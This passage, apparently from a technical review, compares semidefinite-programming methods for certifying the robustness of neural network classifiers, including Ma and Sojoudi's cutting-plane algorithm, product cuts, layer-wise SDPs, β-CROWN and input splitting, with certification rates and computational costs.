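The 2021 version gives running times of 143 to 166 seconds per data point for the 10-layer network. The CGLP takes about 60% of that time.

A round with m directions takes 2m + 1 SDPs. With the initial SDP, the total for T rounds and one safety condition is

1 + T(1 + 2m).

Ten rounds with five directions each therefore take 111 SDPs and 50 CGLPs, compared with one SDP for the plain method. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image for the plain SDP on handwritten digits. At that rate, 111 SDPs would take about 46 hours per image, not counting the CGLPs.

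The CGLP grows quickly as well. If the network has N inputs and neurons in total, x and X together have N + N² entries, and the CGLP needs one condition per entry for every piece. For N = 1,000 and Q = 20, that makes about 21 million conditions. Using the symmetry of X would roughly halve that number.

Ma and Sojoudi reply that most of the coefficients in these conditions are zero, and that specialised solvers for sparse linear programs could make the method scale. General-purpose LP solvers have improved a great deal since 2021, mainly by moving to graphics processors (GPUs). Instead of factorising large matrices, the new solvers repeatedly multiply by a sparse matrix, which suits a GPU. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) compares one such solver, cuPDLP.jl, with a related solver on a single processor thread. On the 20 largest test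 problems, the average time was about 111 seconds on the GPU and 1,623 on the processor. *cuPDLPx* (2025) develops the approach further. *H-PDLP* (2026) also reports competitive speed, but it still trails other solvers, mainly when high accuracy is required. Certification needs accuracy because a small error in a cut's coefficients can make the cut invalid.

Integer programming researchers have looked for alternatives to solving the CGLP. *Monoidal strengthening of simple V-polyhedral disjunctive cuts* (2023) cites experiments by Perregaard and Balas on disjunctions with 16 pieces, in which a different linear program found cuts about ten times faster. Algorithm 1 with Q = 20 has 21 pieces, so a similar gain is conceivable. *Solving a Class of Cut-Generating Linear Programs via Machine Learning* (2023) notes that solving CGLPs repeatedly can be prohibitive even for problems of moderate size.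 Its method produces cuts that depend only on the CGLP's optimal value, so it does not apply directly to Algorithm 1, which requires the coefficients α and β. No solver built for Ma and Sojoudi's CGLP seems to have appeared by late 2026.

A faster CGLP would solve only part of the problem. Even if it took no time, the 10-layer runs would still need 57 to 66 seconds per data point, making them only 2.5 times as fast. Most of that time presumably goes to the SDPs, which Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, call computationally prohibitive for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

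## How does the method compare with other verifiers?

No group seems to have tested Algorithm 1 against another group's verifier on a common benchmark. Ma and Sojoudi ran it only on Iris classifiers, and several later papers discuss it but leave it out of their result tables. A comparison therefore has to rely on the constraints each method adds, how much computation they require and how large a network the method has handled. Most of the other verifiers below work on classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, with an l-infinity ball around each image.

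### Linear cuts

Ma and Sojoudi's argument against linear cuts depends on their Proposition 1, that the SDP already implies the product cut (z − wᵀx)² ≥ 0 for a neuron with input wᵀx and output z. The proposition is correct, because lifting turns the product into vᵀXv, where v has 1 in the place of z and −w in the places of x, and vᵀXv ≥ 0 whenever X is positive semidefinite.

It covers only the product of a neuron's inequality with itself, though. Ma and Sojoudi set aside the products for pairs of different neurons because those terms do not appear in the original quadratic problem. They can still tighten the relaxation. In the example with two inputs between −ε and ε, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), every genuine behaviour satisfies

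(z₁ − x₁ − x₂)(z₂ − x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0,

because neither factor can be negative. The SDP's bound on z₁ + z₂ was (1 + √2)ε, against a true maximum of 2ε. At the solution that attains this bound, the lifted product equals −(√2 − 1)ε²/2, or about −0.21ε². No other solution attains the bound, so adding the cut lowers it.

The upper edge of the triangle relaxation is a simpler linear cut. In the one-neuron example, it is exactly the inequality that closes the gap. Algorithm 1 has to solve two auxiliary SDPs and a CGLP to look for this inequality, whereas Batten and colleagues write it down for every neuron before solving anything, since it depends only on the neuron's range. They prove that the resulting bound is at least as tight as both the LP's and the plain SDP's. Adding a valid constraint cannot loosen the SDP relaxation. The neuron values in any solution of the new SDP also satisfy all the LP's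 constraints, so the LP's maximum is at least as high.

The weakness that this cut fixes also appears in trained networks. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, Batten and colleagues found that the plain SDP certified fewer images than the LP at radii of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, and took longer. The SDP with the triangle cut did better than both.

In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (2022), Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio went further and multiplied the range constraints of neighbouring layers. If a neuron z is at least l′ and a neuron x in the layer before it is at least l, then (z − l′)(x − l) ≥ 0, and lifting makes this linear. Each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers gives three such constraints, which is too many for a large network. Their algorithm therefore adds the constraints for the largest weights first and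 stops after adding 20% of them, which gave most of the improvement in their tests on small random networks.

Ma and Sojoudi report that their method certifies more images than the SDP with only the triangle cut. The share of certified images rose from 75% to 90% on a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, from 35% to 70% on one with eight such layers, and from 0% to 82% on one with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

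The last figure, 0%, is weak evidence about the cuts because it comes from older methods such as the LP and the plain SDP. The 2022 results don't include a figure for the SDP with the triangle cut on that network. Plain interval arithmetic certifies 80% on the same network. In tests published a year later, the same group certified 83% with the triangle cut alone, using better ranges for the hidden layers.

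The increase from 35% to 70% is also uncertain. The 35% comes from Batten and colleagues, who used a radius of 0.026, while the 2022 text gives 0.015 for that network. The discrepancy may be a misprint, but if it is not, the two percentages were measured at different radii and are not directly comparable.

A later rerun found no gain from product cuts. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions of two networks with eight hidden layers and added 10% of the cuts. They certified 41 of 96 images on one network and 56 of 100 on the other, the same as without the cuts, but needed about 7 and 13 times as long, respectively. Their text nevertheless says that the cuts improve the certification rate. The rerun does not refute the 2022 results of Lan and colleagues, who used twice the share of cuts. Ma and Sojoudi's conclusion about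 product cuts is too broad, but it describes this rerun well.

### Non-convex constraints, layer by layer

A second line of work keeps Ma and Sojoudi's non-convex constraint but changes where to impose it. In *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (2023), Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio judge that Algorithm 1 has limited scalability because it solves an SDP with one matrix for the whole network and adds many linear cuts.

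Batten and colleagues had already replaced the plain SDP's single matrix with several smaller ones and proved that the bound stays the same. The plain SDP's constraints involve only products within a layer or between neighbouring layers, so each pair of neighbouring layers can have its own matrix, as long as the matrices agree on the layers they share. For the network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and 784 input pixels, the largest matrix shrinks from 7,953 rows to 2,049.

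Algorithm 1 cannot use this layer SDP as it stands. Its directions φ are eigenvectors of X − x xᵀ for the whole network, so a cut can put weight on the product of two neurons in distant layers, and the smaller matrices have no entry for that product. Lan and colleagues instead choose one direction vᵢ for each small matrix Pᵢ and require

vᵢᵀ(Pᵢ − xᵢxᵢᵀ)vᵢ = 0,

where xᵢ holds the constant 1 and the values of the two layers.

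They choose directions that don't need secants. If a neuron is on for every allowed input, then wᵀx + b − z is always 0. The sum of these differences over all such neurons, plus a constant δ, is therefore always δ. The non-convex condition s ≤ t² then becomes s ≤ δ², which is linear.

The last matrix is the exception, because its combination equals the score, and the score's worst value is not yet known. The algorithm guesses this value, starting from the layer SDP's bound. It then solves an auxiliary SDP, about as large as the layer SDP, to measure how far the constraints are from holding, adjusts the guess and repeats. Lan and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the optimum of the layer SDP with these constraints added. That optimum can still differ from the true worst case, so their claim is weaker than the one Ma and Sojoudi make in Lemma 2.

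The method most similar to the secant cuts is a branching method, also from 2023, by Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*. They prove that the quadratic part of the ReLU condition z² − z(wᵀx + b) = 0 has a matrix with at most one negative eigenvalue. The method therefore needs only one direction per neuron, the eigenvector for that eigenvalue.

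If the non-convex cut holds along this direction, the neuron values satisfy z² − z(wᵀx + b) ≤ 0, because the semidefinite constraint covers the other eigenvectors. The constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ wᵀx + b make the same expression at least 0, so it must equal 0, which means z = ReLU(wᵀx + b). Exactness therefore does not require X = x xᵀ in every direction. For the neuron z = ReLU(x), the direction is (1, √2 − 1), or about (1, 0.41). Algorithm 1 gets nearly the same direction, (1, 0.5), from the SDP's solution.

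Lan and colleagues first add a single long chord for each direction. If the bound is still too weak, they take the direction with the largest violation, halve its range and solve a separate SDP on each half. This requires no CGLP, and the limits of each range follow from the neuron ranges without auxiliary SDPs. But the number of SDPs can grow exponentially with the number of splits, which Ma and Sojoudi's disjunctive cuts were meant to avoid.

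The table below shows the percentage of images each verifier certified on three common digit classifiers. The last row gives the percentage that withstood a standard attack, which is the most any verifier could certify.

| Method | 5 layers of 100 | 8 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SDP | 52 | 22 | 76 |
| Layer SDP with triangle cut | 75 | 35 | 92 |
| The same with product cuts (2022) | 90 | 70 | not reported |
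| The same with one non-convex constraint per matrix (2023) | 83 | 47 | 94 |
| The same with secants and branching (2023) | 80 | 47 | 93 |
| β-CROWN | 78 | 69 | 84 |
| Withstood the attack | 91 | 86 | 96 |

Both non-convex methods improve on the layer SDP, which supports Ma and Sojoudi's explanation for the gap. The product cuts appear to do even better, if the 2022 figures are comparable.

β-CROWN uses bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer, and splits uncertain neurons into an "on" case and an "off" case. It is the strongest rival to the SDP methods here. It took 238 seconds per image on the first network, with help from a GPU, against 1,379 for the branching SDP and 3,749 for the iterative method. On the deeper network it certified 69%, and both non-convex methods stopped at 47%.

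### An exact convex formulation

Ma and Sojoudi start with a loose relaxation and add cuts to bring it closer to exact. In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) start with an exact formulation and then loosen it. They represent each neuron by two nonnegative numbers, its output z and that output minus the neuron's input. For a ReLU, at least one of the two is always zero.

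Their lifted matrix must be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of products y yᵀ in which every vector y has only nonnegative entries. A positive semidefinite matrix is also a sum of products y yᵀ, but its vectors can have negative entries. Errors of opposite sign can then cancel, so a constraint can hold for the sum while failing for the individual vectors. Nonnegative entries prevent this, so every solution is a weighted average of genuine behaviours. The maximum is the true one because an average cannot score higher than the best behaviour in it.

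Brown and colleagues' problem is convex, and all its constraints are linear except the one requiring a matrix to be completely positive. That constraint keeps the problem NP-hard. Even checking whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

The simplest way to loosen that constraint is the doubly non-negative relaxation, which requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite and to have no negative entries. Its extra conditions are product cuts, including the product for pairs of neurons that Ma and Sojoudi set aside and the two products with range constraints that closed the gap in the one-neuron example.

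Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, tested this relaxation on networks with random weights and two inputs and found it exact in all but two cases. Their fast solver matched the exact answer in 95% of cases on the network with ten hidden neurons that Brown and colleagues had used. These results are the best evidence that linear cuts on products can close most of the gap, at least in tiny networks.

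A standard solver for the semidefinite program (SDP) ran out of memory on a network with only 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues avoid the full matrix by writing it as Y Yᵀ, where Y has two columns, and optimising over Y. The problem is then no longer convex, so the solver can stop at a local optimum, which does not give a valid bound. They therefore have to prove separately that the optimum is global, and at present they do so by solving an SDP as large as the one they avoided.

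### How far the methods scale

Standard SDP solvers use interior-point methods. For a matrix with n rows and m constraints, Lan and colleagues give the time per iteration as on the order of n³m + n²m² + m³ and the memory as n² + m². If the constraints cover most pairs of neurons, m grows like n², so the time per iteration grows like n⁶ and the memory like n⁴. Doubling the size of the network then multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. Algorithm 1 adds only a few cuts per round, which keeps m much smaller, but it must solve many SDPs with the full-size matrix.

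In 2020, Sumanth Dathathri and co-workers made an early attempt to avoid interior-point methods. They solved a dual form of the SDP with a first-order method, which takes many steps that each need little computation, and uses far less memory. When Batten and colleagues reran the method, it certified 84% of images on one shallow network, slightly more than the 82% reported for the plain SDP. It certified no images on the four deeper networks within its iteration limit, and its results depended heavily on its settings.

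Boyer and colleagues reduce the number of SDPs instead. Algorithm 1 and the other SDP methods above run once for each wrong class, so a classifier with 100 classes can require 99 runs per image. Boyer and colleagues add variables that select the most dangerous wrong class, which lets one SDP cover all the wrong classes. They also use linear expressions to replace neurons that are on for every allowed input.

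On an image classifier with 100 classes and an l-infinity radius of 0.001, their method certified 121 of 139 correctly classified images, taking 2,091 seconds each. The layer SDP took 72,136 seconds on the one image they tried. The advantage is less clear with only ten classes. On the network with eight layers of 200 neurons, the single SDP certified 71 of 100 images, compared with 56 for the layer SDP, but took more than five times as long. On the network with eight layers of 100 neurons, it was slower and certified fewer images, 25 of 96 against 41.

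Bound propagation remains the usual choice for large networks. Lan and colleagues note that β-CROWN won the field's 2021 verification competition, and Zhang and colleagues still name its successor, α,β-CROWN, as their example of a modern verifier. Boyer and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to compute the neuron ranges that their SDP needs. This is sensible because the SDP is weak without good ranges, and bound propagation finds them with little computation.

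SDP-CROWN (2025) combines the two approaches more closely. It uses SDP theory to derive better linear bounds and then propagates them, so it never solves a large SDP. It has handled networks with about 65,000 neurons, far more than any SDP method above. However, it is designed for l2 perturbations, which limit the overall length of the change rather than the change to each pixel. On a 784-pixel image, an l-infinity radius of 0.026 allows changes with an l2 length of up to 0.73, so certified percentages under the two norms are not comparable. *Affine-Image Propagation* (2026) presents another method meant to be tight and scalable.

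### Splitting the input instead

Ma and Sojoudi also worked with Brendon Anderson and Jingqi Li on a different remedy, which splits the set of allowed inputs into parts, solves a relaxation on each part and keeps the worst bound. In the one-neuron example, this is the same as splitting the range of x for the secant step. In larger networks the two differ, because the secant step can split any combination of neurons, while this method splits only the input.

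Splitting the input has practical advantages over Algorithm 1. It needs no CGLP, a computer can solve the parts in parallel because they are independent, and a smaller input set narrows the ranges of all the neurons. However, the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs or neurons that have to be split.

The choice between an LP and an SDP on each part depends on how many neurons the split fixes as active or inactive. A fine split of a shallow network leaves few neurons that can still switch. This favours the LP, which is exact for the fixed neurons and much faster to solve. If the split is coarse and many neurons can still switch, the SDP is more useful because it links them. With the triangle cut added, the SDP is at least as tight as the LP, but still slower.
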